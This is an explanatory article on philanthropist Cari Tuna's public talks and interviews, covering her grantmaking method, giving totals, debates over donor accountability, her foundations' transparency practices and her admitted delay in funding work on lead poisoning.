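# Cari Tuna's talks and interviews on effective philanthropy

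## Who is Cari Tuna, and where has she spoken about her giving?

Cari Tuna is an American philanthropist and former Wall Street Journal reporter. She and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, are giving away most of a fortune of about $20 billion. She chairs the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that recommends nearly all of the foundation's grants and was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. Moskovitz made the money and then built a second company, Asana, so deciding where to give it fell mostly to Tuna. She has done this since 2011 but speaks about it publicly only occasionally.

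### From reporter to donor

*Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz* (Cha, 2014), a Washington Post profile, gives the fullest account of Tuna's early life. She grew up in Evansville, Indiana, the eldest of three children of two doctors. She studied political science at Yale, spent much of her time at the college paper, and thought she might become a foreign correspondent. Instead, she joined The Wall Street Journal in 2008. She covered the California economy, real estate and higher education, according to *Cari Tuna*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. In 2009 a colleague who had known Moskovitz in college set the two up on a blind date. Tuna told Cha that she realized only after a few more dates that he was likely to become very wealthy.

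In December 2010, Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by the very rich to give away at least half of their wealth. Tuna was 25, and her official biography, Coefficient Giving's *Cari Tuna*, describes her as the youngest signatory in the Pledge's history. Their pledge letter, *Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna* (Moskovitz and Tuna, 2010), carries both names, but the "I" in it is Moskovitz, who helped create Facebook, so it is poor evidence of what she thought. Six months later, *Charity on a grand scale* (Loomis, 2011), a Fortune article on the Pledge's first year, introduced her as the young woman Moskovitz lived with.

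Accounts differ on when she left the Journal. The Associated Press' *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free* (2025) and a Stanford business school case study, *Good Ventures* (Arrillaga-Andreessen and Murray, 2015), both give 2010. Cha gives 2011, and a wiki page titled *Cari Tuna*, which draws on her LinkedIn profile, has her at the paper until April 2011. The later date is probably right, because Tuna recalled in December 2011 that about a year earlier she was still "preparing to transition from reporting", and she joined GiveWell's board in April 2011.

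GiveWell is a nonprofit that researches charities and recommends the ones where a donation does the most good. Tuna came across it in *The Life You Can Save*, a book by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, who argues that people in rich countries can help the very poor at little cost to themselves. Around the same time, a mutual friend introduced her to Holden Karnofsky, a former hedge fund analyst who had co-founded GiveWell in 2007 with his colleague Elie Hassenfeld. In *Our Story*, a letter on the Good Ventures website, Moskovitz and Tuna call an early conversation with Karnofsky a turning point.

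The couple founded Good Ventures in 2011. Tuna first approached the work like a reporting assignment, reading the history of philanthropy and interviewing hundreds of people. At the end of that year, she announced grants in a guest post on the GiveWell Blog. Good Ventures gave $500,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bed nets, and $250,000 to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which supports treatment for parasitic worms. GiveWell ranked the two charities first and second at the time.

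### Three organisations, one donor

Good Ventures holds philanthropic money and has no staff of its own. GiveWell does research that any donor can use. Coefficient Giving grew out of their work together. Karnofsky announced in June 2012 that GiveWell and Good Ventures planned to "act as a single team", and in August 2014 their joint project took the name Open Philanthropy Project. It left GiveWell in 2017 and became an independent organisation.

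Coefficient Giving's staff study causes, investigate possible grants and recommend which ones to make, and Good Ventures pays for them. Some of the couple's money also goes through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity from which the donor recommends gifts. Coefficient Giving also advises other wealthy donors, and it changed its name in 2025 to make that clear. GiveWell is now separate, but in December 2025 it announced that Coefficient Giving had committed $175 million to opportunities GiveWell had identified.

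Tuna chairs both the foundation that provides the money and Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that advises it. She also sits on the board of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that receives some of the money. Her official biography lists all three roles. When she praises GiveWell's rigour or Coefficient Giving's research, she is praising organisations she helps to govern.

Program officers do most of the finding and checking. Each is a specialist whom a funder employs to investigate and recommend grants in one field. *Wringing the Most Good Out of a Facebook Fortune* (O'Neil, 2015), a profile in the Chronicle of Philanthropy, mentions two early hires, Chloe Cockburn for criminal justice and Lewis Bollard for farm animal welfare. The operation was tiny then. Cha found four full-time researchers at the end of 2014, including Tuna and Karnofsky, and a year later O'Neil found ten full-time staff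 and another twenty part-time contributors.

Nearly every profile also ties her to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. The Associated Press explained that many of the movement's followers would fund malaria prevention abroad before a food bank in the United States. Some also care about people who do not exist yet, which leads them to focus on pandemics and AI safety (work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems).

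Cha called the couple pioneers of effective altruism, but Tuna has been more guarded. In 2015 she stressed to O'Neil that she and her colleagues did not agree with everything everyone in the movement says. A decade later she said she preferred to "emphasize the ideas over the label", according to an audio summary of a Forbes profile, *Inside a Billionaire Couple's Plan to Give Away a $20 Billion Facebook*. By then the movement had drawn unwelcome attention for its ties to Sam Bankman-Fried, the jailed cryptocurrency founder. Her remark may partly be a retreat from that scandal, but she was already keeping some distance from the movement in 2015.

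### How much they have given

The published totals run as follows:

- **December 2014:** 61 grants worth nearly $45 million over three years, by Cha's account.
- **December 2015:** $77 million, as O'Neil reported. About a third of it was a single $25 million grant to GiveDirectly, a charity that hands cash to poor households.
- **August 2022:** more than $1.7 billion, according to the EA Forum entry.
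- **November 2025:** more than $4 billion, a figure that appears both in the Associated Press story and in Fortune, where Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife giving away their $20*, put more than $600 million of it in 2025 alone.
- **2026:** more than $5 billion, in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Tuna from the Stanford Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society.

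These totals are rounded, come from different sources and do not all count exactly the same thing, so the difference between the last two does not show how much the couple gave in the few months between them. Still, their giving has clearly grown. In 2014 they hoped to eventually give hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and in 2025 they gave more than thirteen times as much as in their first three years combined.

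Forbes counted $11 billion still in Moskovitz's personal fortune and roughly $10 billion already in the foundation, and noted that the fortune keeps growing while he and Tuna try to give it away. The largest share of their giving so far has gone to global health. Tuna told Stanford PACS that Coefficient Giving also directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025.

### The record of her appearances

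Tuna told O'Neil that, all else equal, she and Moskovitz would like to keep a fairly low profile, but that "being public about our giving feels like a great way to inspire others". She has therefore said little in public for someone who directs this much money, and her public remarks vary in kind.

The Financial Times video is undated, but Good Ventures lists it directly above the Washington Post profile in a newest-first list, so it is probably from 2015. The Vanity Fair date comes from the references of another wiki page titled *Cari Tuna*. The anniversary event in New York took place on 8 May 2025, according to the Gates Foundation's *Press Kit*. Stanford's long interview is also undated, but in it Tuna refers to 2025 as last year.

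| Date | Outlet or event | Format | Main subject | How much of her own voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | GiveWell Blog | Guest post | Early grants, and why she trusts GiveWell | All of it |
| December 2014 | Washington Post, by Cha | Profile | Her career and the search for causes | Many quotations |
| Probably 2015 | Financial Times, with Stephen Foley | Video interview | Causes that others overlook | Spoken; a one-line summary in print |
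| December 2015 | Chronicle of Philanthropy, by O'Neil | Profile | Open Philanthropy's methods and first hires | Some quotations |
| August 2016 | EA Global, with William MacAskill | Conversation on video | "Doing philanthropy better" | Spoken; no transcript |
| September 2019 | Barron's Penta, with Abby Schultz | Interview | Science funding for global health | Interview; an abstract gives the topics |
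| September 2024 | Vanity Fair | Profile | Problems that governments and companies neglect | A few quotations |
| May 2025 | Gates Foundation anniversary, New York | Remarks | The foundation's influence on Good Ventures | Spoken; a short summary in print |
| 2025 | Stanford Philanthropy Innovation Summit, with Rob Reich | Conversation on stage | Choosing causes, and the limits of measurement | Spoken; the organisers' recap in print |
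| November 2025 | Associated Press | Profile from an interview | Free advice for other donors | Some quotations |
| November 2025 | Forbes | Profile, with an audio summary | AI, and the size of the giving | Short phrases |
| November 2025 | Inside Philanthropy | Statement | The change to Coefficient Giving | Two sentences |
| 2026 | Stanford PACS | Questions and answers | Uncertainty, AI, and a change of mind | Nearly all of it |

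The EA Forum entry also cites other articles about her, including Caroline Preston's in the Chronicle of Philanthropy (2012), David Callahan's in Inside Philanthropy (2013) and Marc Gunther's in the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2018). Cha nonetheless called the 2014 profile Tuna's first major interview, which seems fair.

Her appearances cluster around launches. The Post profile came four months after the Open Philanthropy Project got its name and shortly before it planned to announce its first focus areas. Three of the November 2025 items cover the change to Coefficient Giving. The table lists no appearances between September 2019 and September 2024. By August 2022, the couple's grants had passed $1.7 billion.

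Only two items, the guest post and the 2026 interview, give her own words at any length, and both had friendly hosts. The guest post ran on the blog of an organisation whose board she had joined eight months before, but it is still useful because it records what she believed at the start, before she had much to defend. The 2026 interview is the best single source on her thinking. She answers eight questions at length, including one on what she had changed her mind about, though the interviewer never presses her on an answer. The letter on the Good Ventures site is in the first person plural, so readers can't tell which sentences are hers and which are her husband's.

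Tuna's spoken events have left the least in print, though they ought to be the most revealing. The EA Forum lists her 2016 conversation with MacAskill, a philosopher and a leading figure in effective altruism, as a link to a video. There is no transcript, so the listing shows only the conversation's title and that she took part.

The 2025 Stanford session is the bigger loss, because Tuna's remarks survive mainly as the organisers' paraphrase. Reich is a political scientist who wrote a book on why philanthropy is failing democracy, and he advised the US government's AI Safety Institute until January of that year. Stanford PACS's event programme, *Philanthropy Innovation Summit 2025*, lists a 35-minute main-stage session for the two. According to Good Ventures' *Speaking & Writing*, they discussed the value and limits of quantifying impact and the case of lead poisoning. In Stanford PACS's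 *2025 Philanthropy Innovation Summit Session Rapid Recaps*, the organisers report that she stressed evidence-based giving and openness to long-term, high-risk investments. The recap is a fair guide to her themes but doesn't show how she handled a sceptic.

The bibliographic entry for the Barron's interview, *Open Philanthropy project's Cari Tuna on funding global health* (Schultz, 2019), has only a machine-written abstract, which mentions universal flu vaccines and genetic engineering of mosquitoes against malaria. Tuna's exact words would have to come from the interview itself.

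In the profiles, the reporters chose which of Tuna's words to quote. Cha's profile is the most detailed and the warmest. Laura Arrillaga-Andreessen, who vouches for Tuna in it, is a friend and mentor of hers who later co-wrote the Stanford case study, so those two sources are less independent than they look. O'Neil gave more room to doubters, including one who rejected the whole approach. The Forbes summary mostly paraphrases Tuna's reasoning, with occasional quoted phrases, and should carry less weight than a full answer. The Vanity Fair quotations, reproduced on Good Ventures' *In the News* page, are complete sentences, but there are very few of them. Her statement to Inside Philanthropy, on Good Ventures' *In the News* page for more recent coverage, is a supportive comment she made as chair on the day of an announcement.

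TIME named Tuna one of the hundred most influential people in AI in 2024 and listed her and Moskovitz among leading philanthropists in May 2025. Good Ventures' *TIME100 Philanthropy 2025* reproduces a passage that describes the couple and quotes their foundation's mission. Such lists are evidence of her standing with editors but contain almost nothing she said.

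## How does she say a donor should choose what to fund?

Tuna thinks donors should compare many problems before settling on one, and shouldn't assume that the problems they already care about are the best to work on. She came to this view partly by rejecting the advice she got when she started asking people in Silicon Valley how to give. Most told her to pick a worthy cause she believed in, such as poverty, education or oceanography. Others suggested problems that affected her personally. According to Cha, they pointed to Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan's $100 million gift to the school system in Newark, New Jersey, and to Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who has a gene that raises his risk of Parkinson's disease and had given $150 million to work on it.

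Newark was an unlucky example. In *Giving in the Light of Reason* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2018), the journalist Marc Gunther called the effort "ill-fated" and reported that Moskovitz and Tuna had put $5 million into it themselves, in a grant that Open Philanthropy did not vet.

### The case against following your passion

In 2014 Tuna said that starting from a passion "can be a great way to do things", but that a donor who does only that is "leaving a lot of opportunity for impact on the table". Her example was iodine deficiency, which can hold back children's cognitive development and which governments and charities can treat very cheaply by adding iodine to salt. Few people feel strongly about iodised salt, so a donor who starts only from passion will probably never fund it. Tuna told Gunther that she had talked about iodine deficiency with Karnofsky over a Sunday brunch and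 came away wondering how many other promising causes donors were ignoring.

By 2025 she was arguing from the combined effect of donors' choices. She told the Associated Press that following a passion was a valid approach, but that if all major donors did it, philanthropy would miss some of its biggest chances to help, "especially the most disadvantaged people". She had made the same point to TIME that May. The magazine first quoted her as warning against giving only to "things that are important to us", then corrected this to "causes that are close to us". The correction matters because her concern is that donors overlook people far from them. Very rich donors mostly live in rich countries, among people who are also fairly well off, and far from children in villages with malaria.

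The later argument is better because it doesn't depend on any particular donor making a mistake. It is also less demanding, since someone with a favourite cause can agree with all of it and carry on as before. That may have suited Tuna in November 2025, when she was launching a free advice service for wealthy donors. Most of the service's existing partners were not effective altruists.

"There isn't one right answer about how to do the most good," Tuna told the Associated Press. Ten years earlier, she had told O'Neil in *Wringing the Most Good Out of a Facebook Fortune* that she and her colleagues did not think there was "an objectively best cause". Her description of herself has changed more clearly. She said "Yes" when Gunther asked her in 2018 whether she identified as an effective altruist, but by 2025 she preferred, as Forbes put it, to talk about the ideas. She is still critical of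 the original advice, which she told Stanford PACS in 2026 "didn't get us very far".

### From hundreds of causes to a few

In 2011 Tuna began a list of causes in a Google Doc, such as malaria, microfinance, marijuana policy, the arts and nuclear security, and she added others as she thought of them. It grew into a spreadsheet with hundreds of entries. By 2014 the four full-time researchers were dividing up the entries. A researcher first gave each entry a "shallow" investigation, which meant phoning a few experts and reading a few good papers.

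The researcher then applied three tests. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little attention the problem gets from others, especially other large philanthropists. Tractability is whether a funder has a clear way to contribute to progress. A cause that did well then got an in-depth investigation, which could take months and involve conversations with as many as 50 people in the field. During that investigation, the team also looked for a specific project that might make a difference. Arrillaga-Andreessen and Murray describe the process as a "funnel" with shallow, medium and deep stages.

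While she was still narrowing down what to fund, Tuna made what she called "learning grants", some of them alongside bigger foundations. In 2012, on the Gates Foundation's recommendation, Good Ventures gave $1 million to a project in Myanmar to slow the spread of resistance to a malaria drug. At 28, Tuna told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that she wanted to see how large foundations find ideas, vet them and check the results.

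Asteroids are the best worked example of the screening. Coefficient Giving's *Detection of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2013) is the team's published shallow investigation. A large impact could kill an enormous number of people, but the odds were low. Cha puts them at 1 in 100 million for an extinction-level impact, like the one that killed the dinosaurs, and 1 in 700,000 for a global catastrophe. She doesn't give a time span, but these are almost certainly odds per year, which would come to about 1 in a million and 1 in 7,000 over a century.

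A 1 in 7,000 chance of a worldwide disaster is still worth worrying about, but the team ruled asteroids out because the problem was not neglected. "Basically, NASA has this covered," it concluded. According to NASA, astronomers had already found every near-Earth asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs and had made substantial progress on the other dangerous ones.

Researchers at Open Philanthropy noted that work on asteroids lacked funding, which would normally count in a cause's favour. But NASA and Congress were still paying attention to it. In February 2013, a meteor injured many people in Russia on the same day that a 45-metre asteroid narrowly missed Earth. Two Democrats on the House space subcommittee then called for more spending, and the Republican committee chairman announced a hearing. A private donor would have been adding money to work that NASA already considered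 its responsibility.

Other causes passed or failed for different reasons. Supervolcanoes looked less important because the risk from them looked low. Climate change was obviously important, but Karnofsky told Gunther that some similarly important problems were more neglected and more tractable. Farm animal welfare was among the causes that passed. Tuna said that farmers raise billions of animals in terrible conditions and that the entire animal protection movement had been spending no more than $25 million a year on them.

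Biosecurity also passed, even though the US government had invested heavily in it, because everyone the team interviewed agreed that it needed more work. Neglectedness therefore depends on more than how much money a field already receives. It also isn't enough by itself. Tuna told Stanford PACS in 2026 that she and her colleagues try to consider the three tests together, since people may neglect a problem because it is so hard to make progress on. A cause that scores near zero on one test therefore fails, even if it does well on the others.

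The ranking depends heavily on whose lives a donor thinks count, which the tests can't settle. Tuna, Karnofsky and their colleague Alexander Berger, now Coefficient Giving's chief executive, believed that farm animals can probably feel pain and that their suffering matters. A donor who disagreed could apply the same three tests to the same spreadsheet and rule out farm animals at the first test.

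### The next dollar

When O'Neil asked what made a cause "best", Tuna said it was one where "our marginal funding is going to do the most good". Marginal funding is the next dollar on top of what other people already give. It can do much less good than the average dollar before it.

Suppose a vaccination programme has reached a million children in cities at $10 each. The children it hasn't reached live in remote villages and will cost $100 each to vaccinate. The programme's record shows a cost of $10 a child, but a new donation would pay for vaccinations at $100. A programme with a less impressive record that can still reach children for $20 each would be a better choice.

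This is why Tuna cares so much about what other donors are doing, and why she doesn't think any cause will always be the best one to fund. The best choice changes as donors, including her, give more money. By 2018 Open Philanthropy had given $47 million to farm animal groups in 24 countries, in a field that had once spent $25 million a year in total, so donors had presumably filled some of the easiest gaps by then.

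### Taking risks with the money

Tuna told Cha in 2014 that Moskovitz had "more of a natural appetite for risk" than she did. She said that feeling like a steward of the money made her a little risk-averse, and that she had to work against this consciously. In 2026 she told Stanford PACS that the freedom to take risks was one of philanthropy's most underused advantages. Governments have to justify their decisions to voters and companies answer to shareholders, but a foundation can pay for research that might take decades to work. She still didn't find this freedom comfortable, because it meant constantly making decisions she couldn't yet fully defend.

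Her reasoning is close to a venture capitalist's. Berger explained this approach, called "hits-based giving", in a July 2026 debate that Asterisk published as *What should we do about all this AI money?*. He said that perhaps 1% of the bets produce the value of the whole portfolio. If a donor makes 100 grants of $1 million, and one does $1 billion worth of good while the other 99 achieve nothing, the portfolio has still returned ten times what it cost.

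Tuna's historical examples are the birth control pill, which grew out of research that donors had paid for, and the Green Revolution, which spread high-yielding crops through poorer countries. Both looked speculative at the time, she said, and a portfolio with one such success would be extraordinary even if other bets failed. That is true, but two successes can't show how many failures a donor should expect to pay for. Tuna herself told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that she had found little independent analysis of philanthropy's track record, and Good Ventures made small grants to improve that analysis. Speaking to Gunther in 2018, she still referred cautiously to philanthropy's "biggest claimed successes".

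Her main example from her own giving is David Baker, a biochemist at the University of Washington who designs proteins that don't exist in nature. Open Philanthropy gave Baker and his collaborators $11.4 million for research into a universal flu vaccine and the software needed to design it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, had turned down the vaccine proposal as too early and too risky. Companies that sell a new flu vaccine every year had little reason to want one that lasts a lifetime. Baker won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design.

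The grant to Baker was a good one, but it is weaker evidence for backing long shots than it looks. Baker had been designing proteins for about 25 years and already had federal funding for other work, so the risk lay more in the vaccine than in him. Tuna speaks of "new possibilities" for vaccines against flu, syphilis and hepatitis C, not of finished vaccines. A better test of her argument may be Open Philanthropy's offer to reconsider proposals that the NIH had rejected in a competition for high-risk ideas. About 120 scientists resubmitted their proposals, and four teams shared $10.8 million.

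She told Stanford PACS that some other science grants had stalled or produced nothing meaningful, though she didn't name any. She also said that the line between a productive bet and mere speculation isn't always obvious in advance. To draw it, she uses the tractability test, looking for a credible account of how the work could succeed, people with the right expertise, and some possibility of partial progress even when the final goal is far off. Without these, she says, a bet becomes "a pure leap of faith".

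Tuna and her husband fund both safer and riskier work, and she doesn't favour risk for its own sake. A press summary on the Good Ventures site calls their safer giving "bonds", such as malaria prevention, and their riskier giving "moonshots", such as Baker's research. Caution can have downsides too, as Tuna says of her slow start on lead poisoning.

### What passion is good for

Tuna's method gives up some of what donors who care deeply about one disease may bring to it, such as decades of reading, familiarity with the researchers and patience when progress is slow. Ted Miguel, who directed a global development research center at Berkeley, told O'Neil that her team would need expertise in everything from asteroids to criminal justice, and that such broad expertise is very hard to build. William Schambra of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, called it "a total crock" to calculate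 how many future lives a donor might save by preventing catastrophes. He thought the chance that this way of giving would move ordinary donors was "almost infinitesimal".

Tuna's answer to Miguel is to hire specialists. The best answer to Schambra is probably the experience of Kaitlyn Krieger, the wife of Instagram co-founder Mike Krieger. In 2015 the couple promised $750,000 in grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, and she arranged to work there several days a week. She learned about biosecurity, farm animals and global catastrophes, but ended up committed to criminal justice reform, and the couple then started their own fund for it. So passion can come after the research, but Krieger is one donor, and she chose an American cause that people can see up close.

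The Associated Press reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million on Open Philanthropy's advice over two years. Most of it went to global health, though, and Schambra was talking about future lives, so these donations don't quite refute him either.

Tuna also had less to lose than many donors do by comparing causes from scratch. She told Cha that she came to philanthropy with "a blank slate" and was trying to use that as an advantage. A donor who has spent 20 years learning about one disease would lose the use of much of that knowledge by starting over.

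### Who holds the donor to account?

Tuna values the freedom of a foundation that answers to neither voters nor shareholders. Rob Reich, the Stanford political theorist, has argued for years that this freedom also means nobody can stop a foundation from using its money badly. Reich served on GiveWell's board with Tuna and was her partner in the 2025 conversation at Stanford. In Stanford PACS's recap of the session, the organisers mention her view that some of the most meaningful impact is hard to measure, but they don't mention any exchange about accountability.

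Reich made his argument at length in his 2018 book *Just Giving* and updated it in the debate with Berger, hosted by the magazine Asterisk, which receives funding from Coefficient Giving. He defines big philanthropy as "the direction of private assets toward public influence". He therefore sees it as a form of power, which in a democracy calls for scrutiny more than gratitude. His example is Bill Gates, who watched a documentary about a school curriculum while exercising, liked it, and decided to launch a pilot in the United States. Reich said he has ideas about schools while exercising too, but not the money to try them. He also objects that taxpayers subsidise this power through tax breaks.

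Reich nonetheless thinks foundations can be justified. Companies need profits and politicians need to win elections, so both tend to avoid experiments that take a long time to pay off. A foundation can fund these experiments and gather evidence on which ones work. It should then ask the public or a legislature to expand the successful ones, and leave the decision to them. No donor is rich enough to provide a successful programme to everyone forever, so most successes will need government support.

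Tuna's case for risk is nearly the same as the first half of this argument, but in her 2026 interview she doesn't mention the second half, in which the public gets to say no. Reich also limits the kind of bet he would excuse. He told Asterisk's audience that philanthropy can have a longer time horizon than markets or elections, but that claims about what will happen in 300 years are largely guesswork.

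Berger replied that the people who would benefit from a malaria vaccine don't vote in US elections and have too little money to influence drug companies. Tuna makes the same point about diseases of the poor, and it is her best defence. Reich largely accepted Berger's argument. He said his framework doesn't transfer easily to global giving because there is no world government to petition, and he called such aid a worthy "Band-Aid" until a country's own politics can provide a lasting solution.

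The defence is weaker inside the United States. Tuna told Gunther that many of philanthropy's biggest claimed successes came from improving policy, and Reich sees the greatest danger of donors becoming a "plutocratic force" when they try to influence policy. Still, a donor who campaigns for a new housing law has to persuade a legislature to pass it, and that is the kind of approval Reich asks for.

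Her farm animal grants fit his conditions less well. Gunther observed that a funder who seeks out neglected causes almost automatically becomes the dominant funder in them, so its mistakes matter more. Open Philanthropy's money shifted the animal movement toward better conditions for chickens and fish, and away from vegan advocacy and farm sanctuaries. The groups it supported won promises from about 300 US food companies to eliminate battery cages, and none of these promises needed a legislature's approval.

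## What has she shared about her research and mistakes, and with whom?

In her first years as a donor, Tuna put much of her research online, including some frank accounts of what had gone wrong, mainly so that other donors could use it. Open Philanthropy began publishing less about individual grants in 2016. The organization is now called Coefficient Giving and shares more of what it knows by advising wealthy donors directly.

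### Interviews anyone could read

In *Guest post from Cari Tuna* (December 2011), Tuna gave Good Ventures two top priorities, to learn how to do the most good and to become "a great resource for other people". A reader asked in the comments where else a donor could find good research. Tuna replied that other foundations had taught her a lot about particular charities and what had and hadn't worked, but that individual donors couldn't get most of this information. She wanted foundations to publish more of it.

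Good Ventures started a blog, Give & Learn, the following June. In its first post, *Our Vision, Mission & Initial Approach to Giving*, Tuna wrote that the blog would describe what the foundation was thinking, funding and learning "for the benefit of other donors", a practice she called "transparency".

At first, Tuna mostly had interviews to share. Cha compared her and Karnofsky to "reporter-scientists", and Susan Urahn of the Pew Charitable Trusts told Cha that Tuna "takes nothing at face value". Urahn had some reason to praise her, since Good Ventures had given Pew $3 million five months earlier. In August 2012, in Good Ventures' *Notes from Key Conversations*, Tuna announced that the foundation had collected summaries of more than 20 conversations with charities, academics and major foundations. She said this was based on the hypothesis that many donors would make better decisions if donors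 and charities were more honest and detailed about their work.

Tuna let everyone she interviewed change the notes before publication or keep them confidential. In GiveWell's *Sharing notes from conversations* (2012), staff recalled that they had sometimes asked permission only after a call, and that some people felt "ambushed". Most people also disliked the idea of a public recording, and full transcripts took them too long to check. GiveWell therefore began asking in advance, using wording that Good Ventures helped write, and had one staff member produce short notes. The vast majority of its conversations then led to public notes, though these included only what each interviewee was comfortable sharing.

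The notes could still be quite specific. One set, GiveWell's *Conversation between Chris White (PSI Myanmar), Cari Tuna (Good Ventures), and Elie*, covers the malaria project in Myanmar that Good Ventures helped fund. Population Services International (PSI), the charity running the project, had understood from the government that pills containing only artemisinin, which encourage drug resistance, were banned. In June 2012 PSI learned that the ban didn't cover every brand. It also didn't know whether replacing those pills would take more money, and thought it might spend the grant on diagnostic tests instead. Good Ventures' *An update on our grant to Population Services International Myanmar* came out in April 2013 but covered progress only up to September 2012.

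### Publishing the bad news

Tuna was also open about how little she sometimes knew when she made a grant. In Good Ventures' *Learning Grants in Policy Advocacy* (2013), she explained that the foundation made its "learning grants" after only basic checks, because people talk more freely to a supporter. The foundation disclosed that it had given $150,000 to Freedom to Marry, which campaigned for same-sex marriage, on the recommendation of Sean Eldridge. Eldridge was a senior adviser to the group and the husband of Chris Hughes, another Facebook co-founder.

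Good Ventures gave another $150,000 to the Drug Policy Alliance, which it believed was the leading group in its field, and hired independent consultants to check whether this was true. It published a report on the field in July 2013. That September, Good Ventures renewed the grant and still planned to post the consultants' findings on the alliance itself.

By the end of 2014, according to Cha, the team had been "brutally honest" about some disappointing early grants, which had caused tension with nonprofits unused to such scrutiny. Cha doesn't name the grants or the nonprofits, so it is hard to tell how harsh the assessments were.

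Some tension with grantees was probably unavoidable. Karnofsky explained in GiveWell's *Challenges of transparency* (2014) that a funder can hardly discuss its own results without discussing the performance of the groups it funds, and that good groups might avoid a funder who made this risky for them. Staff therefore spent a lot of time agreeing on wording with grantees, and much of what they wrote took weeks or months to publish. Karnofsky had once wondered why foundations published so little, but no longer did. He still thought openness was worth the trouble. Writing for the public made staff check their own thinking, and a sceptical reader could follow the footnotes from any claim to the evidence.

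In 2015 Open Philanthropy was just as open about its new staff. Karnofsky wrote publicly that Lewis Bollard, the new program officer for farm animals, had only three years of work experience and lacked the connections of a more senior candidate. His post on Chloe Cockburn, hired for criminal justice, was 2,800 words long. In *Wringing the Most Good Out of a Facebook Fortune*, Tuna and Karnofsky told O'Neil that such records would let them revisit their thinking years later and would preserve knowledge when people left.

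Berger did revisit the decision to hire Bollard. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he recalled the published worry about Bollard's inexperience and credited Bollard's team with improving the lives of billions of animals. The worry had turned out to be wrong, which probably made it more pleasant to revisit.

Tuna's openness had limits even then. She wouldn't tell O'Neil how much money she and Moskovitz were putting into their foundation.

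### From readers to partners

The New York Times' *Philanthropy in Silicon Valley* (2016) reported that Tuna and her husband hoped to help others become better philanthropists by being open about their process. Tuna told the paper that she expected most of their work "to fail to have an impact". There was little sign yet of other large donors joining in, and the best-known example was the Kriegers' $750,000 contribution.

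Tuna told Stanford PACS in 2026 that she had always intended the research as "shared infrastructure" for any donor with similar principles. In the early years, though, the team mostly built up its capacity to give away her and her husband's money. It could take on more donors only as the couple approached the rate of giving needed to spend down their fortune.

In November 2025 Coefficient Giving formally began offering free advice to major donors. The Associated Press reported that there was no firm minimum, but in the announcement (Coefficient Giving, 2025) Berger invited donors looking to give over $250,000 a year. They can pay into a fund, choose from a list of grants that staff draw up for them, attend a series of learning sessions, or get help with legal and administrative work. Berger noted that three-quarters of the wealthiest American billionaires had given away less than 5% of their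 wealth. Donors commonly told his team that they didn't give more because they lacked confidence in finding outstanding opportunities. That may be true, but this explanation also reflects better on them than wanting to keep the money.

Tuna put the amount from outside donors at over $200 million for 2025. The Associated Press reported more than $300 million over about two years, which overlaps with Tuna's figure, so adding the two would count some money twice. Berger put the 2024 amount at over $100 million, and it more than doubled the next year. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in total in 2025, so roughly a fifth came from donors other than Good Ventures. Its partnerships team grew from two people to ten that year.

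The main reason for the new name was the growth in outside money. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), Coefficient Giving's communications director explained that many people thought Open Philanthropy was the same thing as Good Ventures, while others confused it with better-known organisations. A naming agency suggested "Coefficient Giving". A coefficient multiplies whatever it is paired with, "co" is meant to suggest collaboration, and "efficient" refers to cost-effectiveness.

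The Lead Exposure Action Fund, launched in 2024, was the model for much of this. It is a pooled fund, in which several donors combine their money and a single team finds the grants. The idea of pooling came from a donor who had worked with Open Philanthropy before and had independently decided to focus on lead. Twelve partners eventually committed over $125 million. Philanthropists had previously spent only $10–15 million a year on lead exposure.

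Anna McKelvey, who gives with her husband Jim, a co-founder of the payments company Square, was one of the donors who joined. She told the Associated Press that giving through such groups saved them from competing for staff and doing "double work". Coefficient Giving has since turned all its programs into funds that other donors can join.

### The delay on lead poisoning

The clearest mistake Tuna has admitted to is her team's slowness to act on lead. She told Stanford PACS that they first identified it as a possible focus in 2019 but delayed, partly because they decided to wait for more data and research. Lead permanently harms children's brains and bodies, and she said of the delay that "those are years we can't get back". She concludes that uncertainty "doesn't have to mean inaction", and she and her colleagues now try to remind themselves of this and give money away faster.

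Waiting wasn't obviously foolish at the time. Some of the best evidence that lead poisoning is cheap to reduce comes from Bangladesh, and it wasn't complete in 2019. According to Coefficient Giving, researchers reported that year that turmeric there contained a lot of lead, regulators stepped in, and people's blood lead levels were later found to be about 30% lower. Even before the fund existed, Open Philanthropy and GiveWell were among the biggest philanthropic funders of work on lead in poorer countries.

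Still, I think Tuna's criticism of the delay is right. About a million deaths a year are attributable to lead poisoning, and so little money was going into the field that even modest grants would have stood out. In 2012 she had made grants after basic checks because she expected to learn from them. Early grants on lead might have produced some of the data her team was waiting for.

Her account is also much less detailed than the early blog posts. In 2013 she told readers more about a $150,000 grant than she does about this delay. She doesn't name the other reasons for it, say who decided to wait, or estimate what was lost by waiting.

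### Did the openness last?

Open Philanthropy has only partly kept a promise to share its research. In an interview for Candid's *Transparency Chat*, a GiveWell representative promised to publish Open Philanthropy's conversation summaries, full investigations of causes, and reports on grants with detailed follow-up. According to *Why we don’t write in detail about every grant*, Open Philanthropy generally published an in-depth write-up of most grants until September 2016, when this stopped being the default.

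*Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (Karnofsky, 2016) gave several reasons for the change, including the time involved. Karnofsky had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about the risks of advanced AI, and they still gave only a broad outline of his thinking. Because general readers couldn't see the full case, they rarely offered useful criticism, so staff relied on specialists for it.

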